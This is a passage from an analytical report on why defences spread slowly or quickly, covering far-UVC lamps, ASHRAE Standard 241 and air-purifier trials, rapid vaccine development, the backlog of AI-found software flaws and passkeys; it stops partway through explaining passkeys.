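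In the United States, companies can sell far-UVC lamps for offices and schools without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA does regulate devices sold for medical purposes, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) polices false claims about killing germs. *Whole-Room Microbial Reduction Devices* (Martonicz, 2026) reports that an expert panel on this division of responsibility urged hospital staff to check a device's legal status themselves instead of relying on the vendor. In the European Union, a 2006 directive on workers' exposure to artificial light follows ICNIRP's approach, so employers there cannot simply adopt the higher American limits.

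Far-UVC lamps face little regulation, so manufacturers can sell them quickly, but buyers have no trusted body to confirm that the lamps work. No manufacturer has much reason to pay for a large trial, because its competitors would benefit equally from a good result. Pandora Report's *Lighting The Way* (2025), a commentary on Blueprint's research plan, identifies exposure and product standards as further obstacles and discusses public purchasing as a way to create demand.

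Blueprint published that plan in March 2025 to fill the gap that companies leave. It starts with studies comparable to early drug trials, to establish the dose needed in real rooms and complete the research on biological and chemical effects. Large randomised trials that count infections would follow. By January 2026 Blueprint was inviting proposals for how to run these trials. Nnadi (2026), in *Request for feedback on FIR EOI (Far-UVC protocol)*, asked for advice on a proposed trial that would use nasal swabs as its main measure. The Canadian and Australian trials each covered at least two winters, so a new trial of similar length is unlikely to produce results before 2028.

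## Indoor air standards, ventilation and filtration

Far-UVC is one of three ways to supply a room with clean air, along with bringing in outdoor air and filtering out the droplets that carry germs. Engineers add the three together as equivalent clean airflow, the amount of germ-free air that would reduce airborne germs as much. For example, if a fan brings in 300 cubic feet of outdoor air a minute, and a purifier filters 500 and catches 99 percent of the droplets, the total is 795 cubic feet a minute.

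Since 2023 the United States has had a voluntary standard for how much clean air each kind of room needs during an outbreak. Most randomised trials of cleaner air have found small benefits or none.

### ASHRAE Standard 241

ASHRAE, an American association of heating and ventilation engineers, published Standard 241 in mid-2023. It was the first US standard for controlling infectious aerosols, the tiny airborne droplets that carry germs. According to slides published by the Environmental Law Institute, it began with a White House request for a standard on a "very aggressive schedule". ASHRAE approved it 116 days after its committee began meeting.

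The ASHRAE standard's airflow rates apply only in "infection risk management mode", meant for periods of high risk. Public authorities can decide when the mode is compulsory, and owners can also choose to use it, for example in flu season, according to Building Design + Construction's *New ASHRAE standard aims to reduce disease transmission risk in indoor spaces*. The standard does not define when the risk is high enough. Limiting the higher rates to certain periods saves energy, but the protection then depends on a warning, so most buildings would stay in normal mode while a virus spread undetected.

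The rates are per person, and Sherman, in *Overview of ASHRAE Standard 241*, explains that they are intended to make the risk equal everywhere. The committee used a simulation of an hour spent in each kind of room, which took account of how much virus people emit and how many of them are likely to be infected. These are some of the rates:

| Room | Clean air per person, cubic feet a minute |
|---|---|
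| Warehouse | 20 |
| Office | 30 |
| Classroom | 40 |
| Auditorium or place of worship | 50 |
| Restaurant | 60 |
| Gym | 80 |
| Health-care waiting room | 90 |

The rate doubles if a group will be singing or shouting. The standard covers only germs that drift across a room, because no realistic airflow would protect two people talking face to face.

Prezant (2023), in *Control of Infectious Aerosols for Primary & Secondary Schools*, describes how a building complies. The owner multiplies the rate by the number of people in each room, then checks that the supply is at least as large:

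outdoor air + filtered air + disinfected air ≥ rate × people

If the supply of clean air is too small, the owner can add equipment or let fewer people in. The owner also needs a building readiness plan, which lists the equipment and describes how staff will run it.

A classroom with 25 people needs 1,000 cubic feet of clean air a minute, at 40 per person. In a 9,000-cubic-foot room, that is about 6.7 air changes an hour. ASHRAE's ordinary ventilation standard, 62.1, already requires about 14 cubic feet of outdoor air a minute per person in such a room, or 355 in total. Filters or lamps would have to make up the other 645, which two good portable purifiers could do at full speed.

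The CDC's target of five air changes an hour equals 750 cubic feet a minute in the same classroom, or 30 per person. The two approaches differ more in other rooms. Standard 241 would require 28 air changes an hour in a restaurant of that size with 70 diners. But in a 900-cubic-foot school office, ASHRAE calculates that the CDC target means 150 cubic feet a minute per person, five times the standard's rate. That calculation assumes an average of half a person in the office. With one person, the rate would be 75 cubic feet a minute, still more than twice the standard's.

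### Whether cleaner air reduces illness

The largest reported benefit comes from the Marche region of Italy, which paid for mechanical ventilation in 316 classrooms during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Increasing ventilation reduces SARS-CoV-2 airborne transmission in schools* (Buonanno, Ricolfi and colleagues, 2022) compared these classrooms with 10,125 that relied on windows and leaks, and estimated that mechanical ventilation reduced students' risk of infection by at least 74 percent.

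That estimate is probably too high. Schools had to apply for the money, so those that got it may have been more careful in other ways. The study also counted only cases in clusters, defined as at least two cases in a class at first and at least three from January 2022. The ventilated classrooms had 31 such cases in at most 13 clusters, so a few more or fewer clusters would have changed the result considerably. A Californian study found a much weaker association. Illness absence was 3.4 percent lower when ventilation rose from 8.5 to 15 cubic feet a minute per person, according to Brown University Pandemic Center's *Clean Air in Schools*.

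Randomised studies give better evidence of cause and effect. In *Air cleaning reduces incident infections in day care*, Vartiainen, Ehder-Gahm and colleagues (2024) used purifiers in four Helsinki daycare centres for one of two winters, with the order chosen at random. The average clean air supply rose from 31 to 74 cubic feet a minute per person, and infections fell by 18 percent, with a plausible range of 2 to 31 percent. But the analysis included only 51 children instead of the planned 188. The study also had no dummy purifiers, so the parents who reported the illnesses could have known when the purifiers were running.

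If infections were proportional to the amount of virus in the daycare air, that much extra clean air would have prevented about 58 percent of them. The actual reduction was smaller, which suggests that many children caught their infections through close contact or outside daycare.

Results from other schools are mixed. *HIFIVE* (Vieira, Bartell and colleagues, 2025) tested purifiers in 17 Los Angeles schools, with each classroom getting a working purifier in one year and a dummy in the other. The working purifiers reduced fine particles by 40 to 50 percent but did not affect attendance. The ratio of attendance with working purifiers to attendance with dummies was 1.000, with a plausible range of 0.997 to 1.003. If 7 percent of pupils are away on a typical day, absences are unlikely to have changed by more than about 4 percent. But the schools already had good filters in their central ventilation,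 so there were few particles left for the purifiers to remove.

*The Efficacy of Portable Air Filters in Classrooms on Indoor Air Quality* (Lau, Bovaird and Nosham, 2026) found no year-round effect on illness absence in 317 Nebraska classrooms. Absence fell in autumn and spring but hardly at all in winter, when flu is most common, so the seasonal benefit may be due to chance. Each purifier cleaned at most 347 cubic feet of air a minute, about half of what the example classroom would need in addition to ordinary ventilation.

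*The Effect of Air Purifiers in Schools* (2025) reports a more encouraging result from a trial in five Milan primary schools, where purifiers reduced absence by 12.5 percent. Milan has poor air quality, so some of the benefit may have come from removing pollution instead of germs.

*Air Purifier Intervention for Respiratory Viral Exposure in Elementary Schools* (Sun, Haghnazari and colleagues, 2025) measured viruses in the air of 200 American classrooms, each with either four real air purifiers or four dummies. The estimated odds of high exposure were half as high with real purifiers, but the plausible range ran from a 92 percent reduction to more than a threefold increase. Classrooms with real purifiers did have, on average, about one fewer type of virus in their air.

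The British care-home trial that found no benefit from filters started with 95 homes, four of which withdrew. *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* (Hay, Brierley and colleagues, 2026) reports that residents with filters in their bedrooms and shared rooms had 0.99 respiratory infections per winter, compared with 1.04 for those without. The adjusted rate was 8 percent lower with filters, but the plausible range ran from 36 percent lower to 33 percent higher, so the trial could have missed a worthwhile reduction of a quarter.

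The purifiers in those homes also ran on quiet settings. A bedroom unit cleaned about 35 cubic feet of air a minute and a unit in a shared room about 94, while Standard 241 calls for 50 per person in both places. A lounge with one unit and ten residents would have been far below the standard unless it had good ventilation. Hay and colleagues considered this explanation but doubted that care homes would accept the cost, noise and draughts of stronger purifiers. If they are right, the trial is a good test of the benefit care homes would actually get from purifiers, even though it is a poor test of what clean air can do.

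*Air Purifiers and Acute Respiratory Infections in Residential Aged Care* (Abdul Khadar, Sim and colleagues, 2024) tested bedroom purifiers on 135 residents of three Australian aged care homes. Each purifier cleaned at least 235 cubic feet of air a minute, though residents could turn it down at night. Of the residents with working filters, 24.8 percent caught a respiratory infection, compared with 34.2 percent of those with dummy filters. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

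Benefits may therefore be larger where purifiers supply a lot of air or where the air was bad to begin with. But the studies with the largest benefits were also small or not randomised, which makes them the most likely to overestimate effects. None of the randomised trials came close to the fourfold cut in transmission that Buterin guessed cleaner air could achieve. Cleaning the air in every building would probably do more than cleaning it in a single daycare centre or bedroom, but people would still infect each other at close range.

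### Voluntary standards and binding rules

Standard 241 is binding only where a government or building code adopts it. In its *2026-27 Public Policy Priorities*, ASHRAE still asks for model building codes, the templates for many local codes, to refer to the standard, so its adoption in codes is at best incomplete. There is no public count of buildings that comply. According to *Bridging the Gaps* (English and Zaatari, 2025), a practical obstacle is that the standard's 25 room types do not match those in ASHRAE's other standards, so designers have to work out which rate applies.

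In May 2023, the CDC adopted a target of five air changes an hour, but the target is only advisory. Ordinary ventilation rules are binding in many places, but Prezant argues that they don't adequately cover how owners should run their systems after construction. An earlier study by Lau's group found that nearly 70 percent of 220 classrooms in the American Midwest had less ventilation than Standard 62.1 recommends.

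Belgium went further with a law passed in November 2022, which covers enclosed places open to the public, such as restaurants and gyms. The stricter of its two reference levels is 40 cubic metres of clean air per person per hour (about 24 cubic feet a minute), including at least 25 cubic metres of outdoor air. A venue can instead meet that level by keeping carbon dioxide below 900 parts per million. The law provides for carbon dioxide meters, risk assessments and certification, but left the timing of its main duties to later decrees.

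Carbon dioxide meters are a cheap way to check how much outdoor air a room is getting, since people breathe the gas out and ventilation removes it. But they cannot detect the benefit of filters or germicidal lamps. *Air Cleaners and Respiratory Infections in Schools* reports that purifiers in two Swiss school classes removed 77 percent of particles without changing carbon dioxide levels.

In September 2025, governments and organisations launched a legally non-binding global pledge on healthy indoor air at an event alongside the United Nations General Assembly. BREATHE, a programme of the US health research agency ARPA-H, funds sensors that detect germs in indoor air and software that adjusts a building's ventilation or disinfection in response. Such systems could make the standard less dependent on an official warning, but the programme is still at the research stage.

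Some schools have improved their air without a mandate. Los Angeles installed better central filters because of COVID-19, and WSP's *Air Filtration in London Schools* (2025) describes filters in five schools under a programme run by the city's mayor. A lack of official guidance can also limit research. In *Class-ACT*, Noakes, Burridge and colleagues (2023) planned to test filters and ultraviolet devices in British primary schools, but dropped the ultraviolet part because there was too little guidance on using the devices in schools.

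### Costs and energy

Hay and colleagues estimate that a purifier costs about £240, plus £27 for electricity and £62 for a new filter each year. Fifteen purifiers would cost a care home about £10,275 over five years, or £59 per resident a year in a home with 35 residents. These costs are for running the purifiers at the low airflow that showed no benefit.

The example classroom would need seven purifiers on their quiet setting to supply the missing 645 cubic feet a minute. At the same prices, they would cost about £67 per person to buy and £25 per person a year to run. Two stronger machines would take up less space, but teachers might turn them down because of the noise.

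The usual objection to more ventilation is the energy needed to heat or cool the extra outdoor air. Warming 645 cubic feet of air a minute from freezing to 20°C takes about 7 kilowatts, though equipment that recovers heat from the outgoing air can save much of this. The seven purifiers would use roughly 90 watts, judging by Hay and colleagues' estimate of electricity costs. They would not replace ordinary ventilation, because their filters do not remove carbon dioxide.

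*Life-cycle cost comparison of portable air cleaners and ventilation systems* (2026) compares the full costs of air purifiers and expanded ventilation for a daycare centre that already has mechanical ventilation. Buying purifiers costs up to 70 percent less than expanding the ventilation to supply the same amount of clean air. For a single year, renting them can be up to 80 percent cheaper. Renting would therefore suit a standard that applies only in emergencies, but in a pandemic every building operator would want to rent purifiers at the same time.

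## Rapid and open-source vaccines

Air-cleaning equipment can be installed before a new virus appears, but a vaccine usually can't be ready by then. Buterin's deadline for a locally made, open-source, needle-free vaccine was one month from the start of a pandemic. The first COVID-19 vaccine took 326 days, and human trials took most of that time.

### Where the time goes

According to Healio's *CEPI's moon shot* (2022), Britain approved the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine 326 days after the coronavirus's genetic sequence was published in January 2020. The first volunteer received the vaccine after 103 days, the trials took another 209, and approval came 14 days after the final result.

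Other developers were faster at some steps. These are the best times from the COVID-19 pandemic:

| Step | Time | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence the virus | 2 days | A laboratory in Shanghai |
| Design the vaccine | 2 days | Moderna and US government scientists |
| Make a first batch for trials | 25 days | Moderna |
| Test it in people | 209 days | Pfizer and BioNTech |
| Approve it | 14 days | British regulators |
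| Start giving it to the public | 6 days | Britain's health service |

Together they total 258 days, about four fifths of them for trials. The last row covers only the first injections. A year later, more than half the world's population had received a dose, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had.

### RaDVaC and PopVax

RaDVaC and PopVax, the two vaccine projects on Buterin's 2023 list, had both received money from Balvi, a fund he set up with a cryptocurrency windfall. Balvi requires the work it funds to be open source.

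RaDVaC is a group of American scientists who started work in March 2020. One of its founders, Preston Estep, took the first dose of its nasal vaccine on 30 March. The vaccine consisted of short pieces of viral protein, and the group published instructions for making it. By early 2021, hundreds of people had reportedly taken some version of the vaccine, and by January 2022 RaDVaC had published twelve versions.

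RaDVaC produced an open-source, needle-free vaccine within about a month of its founding. But nobody knows whether it works, because people who dose themselves have no comparison group and no controlled trial results appear to be public. RaDVaC once estimated that even a fairly small trial would cost around $10 million, four times what Balvi gave the group in 2022.

PopVax, an Indian company, has got further with regulators. Its COVID-19 vaccine, PVX-001, uses messenger RNA (mRNA) that carries instructions for the recipient's cells to make a protein. The protein assembles itself into a ball covered in copies of a piece of the virus, a shape that tends to provoke a strong immune response. In PopVax's tests on mice, an early version produced over 20 times as many neutralising antibodies as the mRNA sequence from an approved vaccine at the same dose.

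*PopVax Goes Clinical* (Sankaran, 2026) reports that the first two volunteers received PVX-001 in Melbourne on 31 August 2026. By 6 October, 14 of the planned 36 had received it, with no serious adverse events. Sankaran, the company's founder, says production takes PopVax a week. But Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik backs PopVax's open source Covid vaccine push* reported in March that the batch for the trial was already finished, about five months before its first use.

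The trial should have started much earlier. In November 2024, PopVax announced that a US government institute would run it under Project NextGen, a federal programme for better COVID-19 vaccines. MTEC's *PopVax Private Ltd* gives early 2025 as the expected start. Bastian (2026) writes in *More Trials, More Results—and an Open Source mRNA Vax* that the incoming administration apparently cancelled it, and PopVax lost about a year and a half.

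When Buterin claimed progress on open-source vaccines in January 2025, PopVax had not yet tested its vaccine on anyone. The vaccine is not open source yet. PopVax plans to release the design and manufacturing information after the vaccine's first trial, and has promised not to enforce its patents against anyone who uses them for vaccines against betacoronaviruses, the group that includes the COVID-19 virus. That promise would not cover an influenza vaccine. A country with the instructions would also need a factory. PopVax spent four and a half years building its design tools, delivery system and manufacturing process.

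PVX-001 is an injection, but PopVax is also developing a needle-free influenza vaccine delivered by a dissolving skin patch. The company won $2 million from a US agency for this work in January 2025, according to BioSpectrum India's *Hyderabad-based PopVax wins $2 M to accelerate development of influenza vaccine* (2025).

### Nasal vaccines and computer-designed antigens

A nasal vaccine avoids needles. It may also produce immunity in the lining of the nose and throat, where a respiratory infection starts, and so might reduce transmission better than an injection does.

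Evidence from human trials is still limited. Bastian describes a 35-person trial of a nasal COVID-19 vaccine from the American company Castlevax. No participant had a serious reaction, but the signs of immunity were inconsistent and the trial was too small to be conclusive. A second trial, with 200 people, finished recruiting in July 2026. *Early-Stage Clinical Trial Demonstrates Promise of Intranasal Influenza Vaccine* (Kotz, 2025) reports that a nasal vaccine for H5N1 bird flu produced immune responses to several strains.

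Vaccine tablets are another needle-free option. The main results of a mid-stage trial of Vaxart's COVID-19 tablet are due in early 2027, according to PLOS's *A bumper month of clinical trial news* (2026). In an earlier count, PLOS found that 34 nasal, inhaled or oral COVID-19 vaccines had reached human trials. Five had been authorised somewhere, but none by a regulator that the World Health Organization (WHO) lists as meeting its highest standards.

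Researchers have also started to use computers to design antigens, the parts of a vaccine that the immune system learns to recognise. The University of Cambridge's pEVAC-PS is meant to protect against the whole family of viruses related to SARS, including ones that have not yet infected people. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes it as the first vaccine tested in humans whose active component came entirely from computer simulations. In the trial, the vaccine was safe and produced modest immune responses. The trial began in December 2021 and its results came out in June 2026, so designing the antigen faster would have made almost no difference to when the results arrived.

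In 2022, South Korea approved SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine that displays a natural piece of the virus on a computer-designed particle. The vaccine shows that computer design can contribute to an approved product, although it arrived long after the first COVID-19 vaccines.

### The 100 Days Mission and American funding

The main official effort to speed up vaccines is the 100 Days Mission. It comes from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, and the G7 and G20 back it. CEPI wants a vaccine ready for first authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days after a new pandemic virus is recognised. Even if the mission succeeds, most people would wait longer than 100 days for a dose.

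About 1.6 million people had died of COVID-19 by the time the first vaccine arrived, compared with 200,000 at the 100-day mark, which is why CEPI's Melanie Saville, quoted in Healio, says having a vaccine within 100 days would matter.

The plan is to do most of the work before an outbreak. Devex describes a library of prototype vaccines for roughly 25 families of viruses. When a new virus appears, developers would change the antigen in the prototype for its closest relatives. Provided someone has paid for earlier trials of that prototype, developers would already know how the vaccine behaves in people and what dose to use.

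CEPI is also trying to make vaccines easier to deliver. It has promised up to $8.9 million to Immunoscript, an Indian company with an RNA vaccine that does not need a freezer (CEPI, *India ramps up Disease X preparedness with $8.9 million funding boost*, 2026). Most mRNA vaccines need ultra-cold storage, which many rural clinics do not have.

The United States, by contrast, cut its support for mRNA vaccines in 2025. In May, its health department cancelled a $590 million award to Moderna for pandemic influenza vaccines, and in August it announced that it was ending 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against infections of the nose and throat. This argument has some merit, since the COVID-19 vaccines prevented severe illness far better than they prevented infection. But preventing severe illness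 saves lives in a pandemic, and mRNA is the quickest established way to make a vaccine for a new virus.

CEPI later offered Moderna up to $54.3 million for a late-stage trial of its pandemic influenza vaccine, less than a tenth of the cancelled award. American policy toward mRNA has been mixed, however. Cannon (2026) reports in *Industry Insights* that FDA advisers unanimously backed Moderna's mRNA vaccine for seasonal influenza.

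In July 2026, US health agencies asked for $33.2 billion over three years for BARDA, the office that develops and buys vaccines and drugs for emergencies. BARDA would get $5.3 billion if funding stayed flat, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*. The request is the agencies' own estimate of need, and Congress does not have to fund it.

### The 2026 Ebola outbreak

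The Democratic Republic of the Congo declared its Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak on 15 May 2026. Scientists already knew the virus, so developing a vaccine was easier than it would be for a new or engineered virus. But Bundibugyo had caused only two earlier outbreaks, and Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* explains that researchers had concentrated on the more common Zaire virus. The licensed vaccine, Ervebo, protects against Zaire, and nobody knew whether it would also work against Bundibugyo.

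| Date in 2026 | Days since declaration | Event |
|---|---|---|
| By 23 July | 69 | A Bundibugyo vaccine from the University of Oxford is in its first human trial |
| Mid-August | About 90 | The government asks for Ervebo from the international stockpile |
| 21 August | 98 | The first Ervebo doses reach Kinshasa |
| Second half of October | Over 150 | A trial called Tumaini begins testing Ervebo against Bundibugyo |
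| 30 November | 199 | The Oxford vaccine joins Tumaini |

allAfrica's *DR Congo Receives 70,000 Ebola Vaccine Doses As Bundibugyo Outbreak Spreads* (2026) reports that the government made its request only the week before the approval on 20 August. The first doses arrived a day after the approval, so transport accounts for very little of the 98 days. Most of them passed before anyone asked, probably in large part because of the doubt about whether Ervebo would help. By then the outbreak had killed more than 2,500 people. Of the 70,000 doses, 50,000 were for health workers and 20,000 for the trial, according to Xinhua's *DR Congo receives 1st batch of Ebola vaccine doses* (2026).

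Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine reached its first volunteer in 2020, 65 days after the virus's sequence came out. The Oxford vaccine took about as long, then needed at least another 130 days to enter a trial that could show whether it prevents disease. CEPI's *Final preparations underway for pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial* (2026) shows that the Tumaini trial was still waiting for ethical and regulatory approval on 13 October. On 4 November, after reviewing the early human data, WHO's advisers recommended adding the Oxford vaccine and one from Moderna to the trial.

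The Serum Institute of India has made about 620,000 doses of the Oxford vaccine, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026), so by the end supply was not what delayed it. CEPI is funding both new vaccines. The US State Department is also backing the programme, so the US is again helping to fund an mRNA vaccine.

By 29 November, DR Congo had recorded 12,366 confirmed cases and 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026). Even a vaccine that works will be hard to use there. AP's *Congo receives more than 16,000 doses of Ebola vaccine* (2026) describes armed conflict, attacks on medical staff, and mine workers who move from place to place. Tumaini offers vaccination to contacts of confirmed cases, so its teams have to find those contacts first.

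The country's previous Ebola outbreak, in 2025, shows how much time a finished vaccine saves. The Zaire virus caused that outbreak, and health workers began giving the Ervebo vaccine ten days after the declaration, which is within Buterin's month. The outbreak ended with 64 cases. The vaccine only partly explains why there were so few, because the outbreak was also in a remote and less violent area.

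### How far AI can shorten the wait

Human trials limit how quickly a new vaccine can be developed. Even if AI had made every other step instant, the first COVID-19 vaccine would still have taken 209 days. AI can draft trial plans and applications, predict where cases will occur, and help pick a design that is less likely to fail, all of which could save weeks. But volunteers in the Pfizer trial received their two doses three weeks apart, and the main analysis counted infections only from a week after the second dose, so a volunteer's result could not count until 28 days after the first dose.

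A trial also has to wait for people to catch the disease. Suppose that 10,000 people get a vaccine that prevents 80 percent of infections and 10,000 get a dummy, and that one unprotected person in 1,000 catches the virus each week. The trial will see 10 infections a week in the dummy group and two in the vaccine group. Pfizer planned its final analysis around 164 infections:

164 / (10 + 2) ≈ 14 weeks

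With a tenth as many infections in the population, the same trial would take more than two and a half years. Detecting an outbreak early makes the wait longer, because there are fewer cases to learn from. RaDVaC has proposed avoiding the wait by deliberately exposing vaccinated volunteers to a series of related viruses, starting with mild ones. Researchers could do that before a pandemic, though it would not prove that the vaccine stops a virus that does not exist yet.

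Regulators can also accept antibody measurements instead of infection counts for types of vaccine they already know well. On 30 June 2022 the FDA asked for COVID-19 boosters matched to new Omicron variants, and authorised them 62 days later. It relied on human trials of similar boosters and on tests of the new ones in mice. Two months is probably close to the fastest possible today for a familiar virus. CEPI's library would extend this shortcut to new viruses with familiar relatives. AI could help most here, by designing antigens that cover a whole virus family before anyone needs them.

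If no vaccine has been tested against a related virus, a vaccine made in a month would have to go to the public almost untested. The COVID-19 vaccine built with the same technology as Oxford's Bundibugyo vaccine caused dangerous blood clots in very roughly one recipient in 100,000, and doctors discovered this only after millions had taken it. A vaccine with that risk would harm about 10,000 people if a billion received it. That would be hard to justify for a mild disease but easy for a fast-spreading virus that kills half the people it infects.

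## Why some defences spread slowly and others fast

Slow approval cannot be the whole reason that some defences spread slowly. Regulators have to approve a vaccine before the public can have it, but American companies can install far-UVC lamps in their offices without approval, and few have. The table includes ordinary software repair and two cyber defences that have spread much faster: passkeys, which replace passwords, and memory-safe programming languages, which prevent a common kind of software flaw.

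| Defence | Who pays | Who benefits | Whose permission it needs | Can one firm switch it on for everyone? | Adoption by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | The developer | Everyone who uses the software | Nobody else's | Yes, in its own products | Major browsers and parts of Amazon's cloud; a tiny share of all code |
| Community Notes | The platform, plus volunteers' time | Readers | The platform's | Yes | X, with partial versions on other large platforms |
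| Prediction markets | Traders | Traders and news readers | Financial and gambling regulators' | Only where the law allows | Over $120 billion of trading a month, much of it on sport |
| World ID | Investors | Websites and their users | Privacy regulators' and each user's | No | About one person in 460 |
| EU wallet | Governments | Residents and the services they use | EU and national authorities' | No | Three of 27 states by mid-September |
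| Metagenomic sequencing | Donors and governments | Everyone a new virus could reach | Sewage works' and health departments' | No | About 4% of Americans |
| Far-UVC lamps | Building owners | Occupants and anyone they might infect | The owner's | No | Uncounted, but very low |
| Cleaner air (Standard 241) | Building owners | Occupants and anyone they might infect | The owner's | No | Uncounted; voluntary |
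| Rapid open-source vaccines | Governments and donors | Recipients and their contacts | Drug regulators' | No | PopVax's first human trial |
| Software repair | Developers, then whoever runs the software | Users | The maintainer's and the machine owner's | Only with automatic updates | About an eighth of the flaws Anthropic has reported |
| Passkeys | Platforms and websites | Account holders and websites | Each website's and user's | Largely | About 5 billion in use |
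| Memory-safe code in Android | Google | Android users | Nobody else's | Yes, in new versions | Most new system code |

### Testing the explanations

The sociologist Everett Rogers argued in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), still the standard account of how inventions spread, that people adopt something sooner if they can try it cheaply and see the results. Most of d/acc's technologies are preventive innovations, like seat belts. Rogers later described such innovations as especially slow to spread, because the reward for adopting one is that something bad does not happen.

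For a defence to spread fast, its benefit has to be visible to whoever pays for it, even if the public never notices. This fits the slow spread of sewage sequencing, which may find nothing new for years. It also fits exceptions such as British hospitals' sequencing of patients' samples, which helps doctors treat those patients. Browser users don't notice verified cryptography, but the engineers who chose it could probably see that it saved them from bugs.

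Some defences may also spread slowly because most of the benefits go to people other than those who adopt them. Suppose that cleaner air costs an office owner $1,000 a year and prevents $3,000 worth of illness, but only $500 of that saving reaches the owner. The owner would lose $500 a year on a purchase that leaves society as a whole $2,000 better off. World tried to solve this by paying people to enrol, but regulators objected. Community Notes is a partial exception because its volunteers help strangers without being paid, though writing a note takes much less effort than refitting a building.

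Slow approval explains the delays to vaccines and the EU wallet, but it explains little about cleaner air, since ASHRAE approved its standard quickly. Prediction markets grew enormously during an unresolved legal fight with American states. Far-UVC lacks a trusted certificate, which is itself an obstacle, so more regulation might speed up its adoption.

Objections to intrusive technology matter a great deal for World but little for other defences. Even with World, people may not be objecting to biometrics alone, since they routinely unlock passkeys with a fingerprint or face, which their phone checks without sending it to anyone.

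People also point out that an attacker needs only one working copy of a tool, while a defence has to protect nearly everyone. This helps explain why attackers can get ahead, but not why passkeys spread faster than air filters, since it applies to both. It is also less true of some defences, such as a passkey, which protects its owner's account even if nobody else has one.

Most of the defences that spread fastest have one organisation that can decide for millions of people and benefits from doing so. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make the related political argument that restricting AI companies looks easier than making society more resilient, because a president can impose restrictions almost alone, while resilience requires legislators, agencies and local bodies to work together. A dozen hand-picked cases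 cannot prove that central control is decisive. Fast adoption also doesn't mean that a defence works well. For example, many false posts have no Community Note.

### The backlog of unfixed flaws

Software repair has the clearest gap between finding a problem and protecting people from it. AI models found under 20 percent of the flaws in one academic benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also uses its models to look for flaws in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. It lists its findings in a public ledger.

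VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked fixed in the Glasswing ledger on 2 November. Another 4,866 had gone to maintainers, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). On the dashboard that accompanies the ledger, Anthropic (2026) counted 629 patched out of 5,087 reported, which is still only 12 percent. The ledger may show fewer fixes because it withholds most details of a flaw until its disclosure window closes.

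The backlog of unpatched reports is growing. In May, the dashboard showed 1,596 reports and 97 patches, as quoted by Openwall (2026). Since then, Anthropic has sent about 21 reports a day, and maintainers have patched about three a day. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the remaining 4,458 reports, even if no more arrived. This estimate is rough because many reports are recent, some are wrong, and Anthropic has removed duplicates from its totals.

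VulnCheck treats the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. Some of these partners are patching quickly. One Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, according to Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update*.

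### From a suspected flaw to a protected user

Delays begin before anyone contacts a maintainer, because someone has to check that the flaw is real. By November, Anthropic had 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 percent of those, but Anthropic also sends maintainers thousands of reports without this review, many of them at the maintainers' request. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the first 34 reports he examined and rated six as minor. Checking would be faster if reports included a working demonstration of the attack.

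After a vulnerability is reported, the maintainer has to respond, but about 1,450 of Anthropic's reports had received no acknowledgement by November. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says the company will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days of silence instead of 30. Paying maintainers would probably help more, because a coordinator cannot give volunteers more time.

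Writing the patch is the step AI can most obviously shorten, and Anthropic tries to include a patch with each report. A maintainer still has to check that the patch doesn't break anything, which is easier if the project has good automated tests. Some repairs will stay slow even with AI's help, because a flaw in a shared technical specification may require several companies to change their products together, and a power station cannot restart its control system whenever a patch appears.

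A patch to an open-source component also does not protect products that contain an older copy until their manufacturers notice the change, test it and release their own updates. With an inventory of the components in each product, manufacturers would at least know which products are affected.

The last delay is the time between a patch's release and its installation, which Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, calls the "patch gap". This gap is more dangerous now that attackers can use AI to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Automatic updates shorten the gap. A company can also switch off the vulnerable feature remotely until users have the patch.

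These delays add up, so shortening one of them has a limited effect. If checking takes 20 days, a response 15, writing and testing the patch 25, distribution 20 and installation 40, users wait 120 days. If an AI writes and tests the patch in one day, they still wait 96 days.

Google's Project Zero, the flaw-finding team Silvanovich belongs to, is trying to speed up the whole process with deadlines. It now publishes flaws 90 days after reporting them, whether or not a patch exists, and will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. From January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. Both argue that secrecy protects users less than it did, because when one AI finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

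Software companies told Project Zero that an immediate cut to its deadlines for fixes would expose users to unfixed flaws. They also feared that engineers would fix the flaws with deadlines before more serious ones, and that some companies would stop trying to meet the deadlines. Project Zero is therefore shortening them gradually. Deadlines should work best on companies with engineers to spare, while a volunteer with forty reports to handle may miss them.

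### How passkeys stop phishing

In a phishing attack, a fake website tricks someone into typing a password, which the attacker then uses on the real site. A passkey removes the password. The user's device creates a pair of matching keys, keeps the private one and gives the public one to the website. At each sign-in, the website sends a new random number, and the device replies with:

signature = sign(private key, random number, web address)

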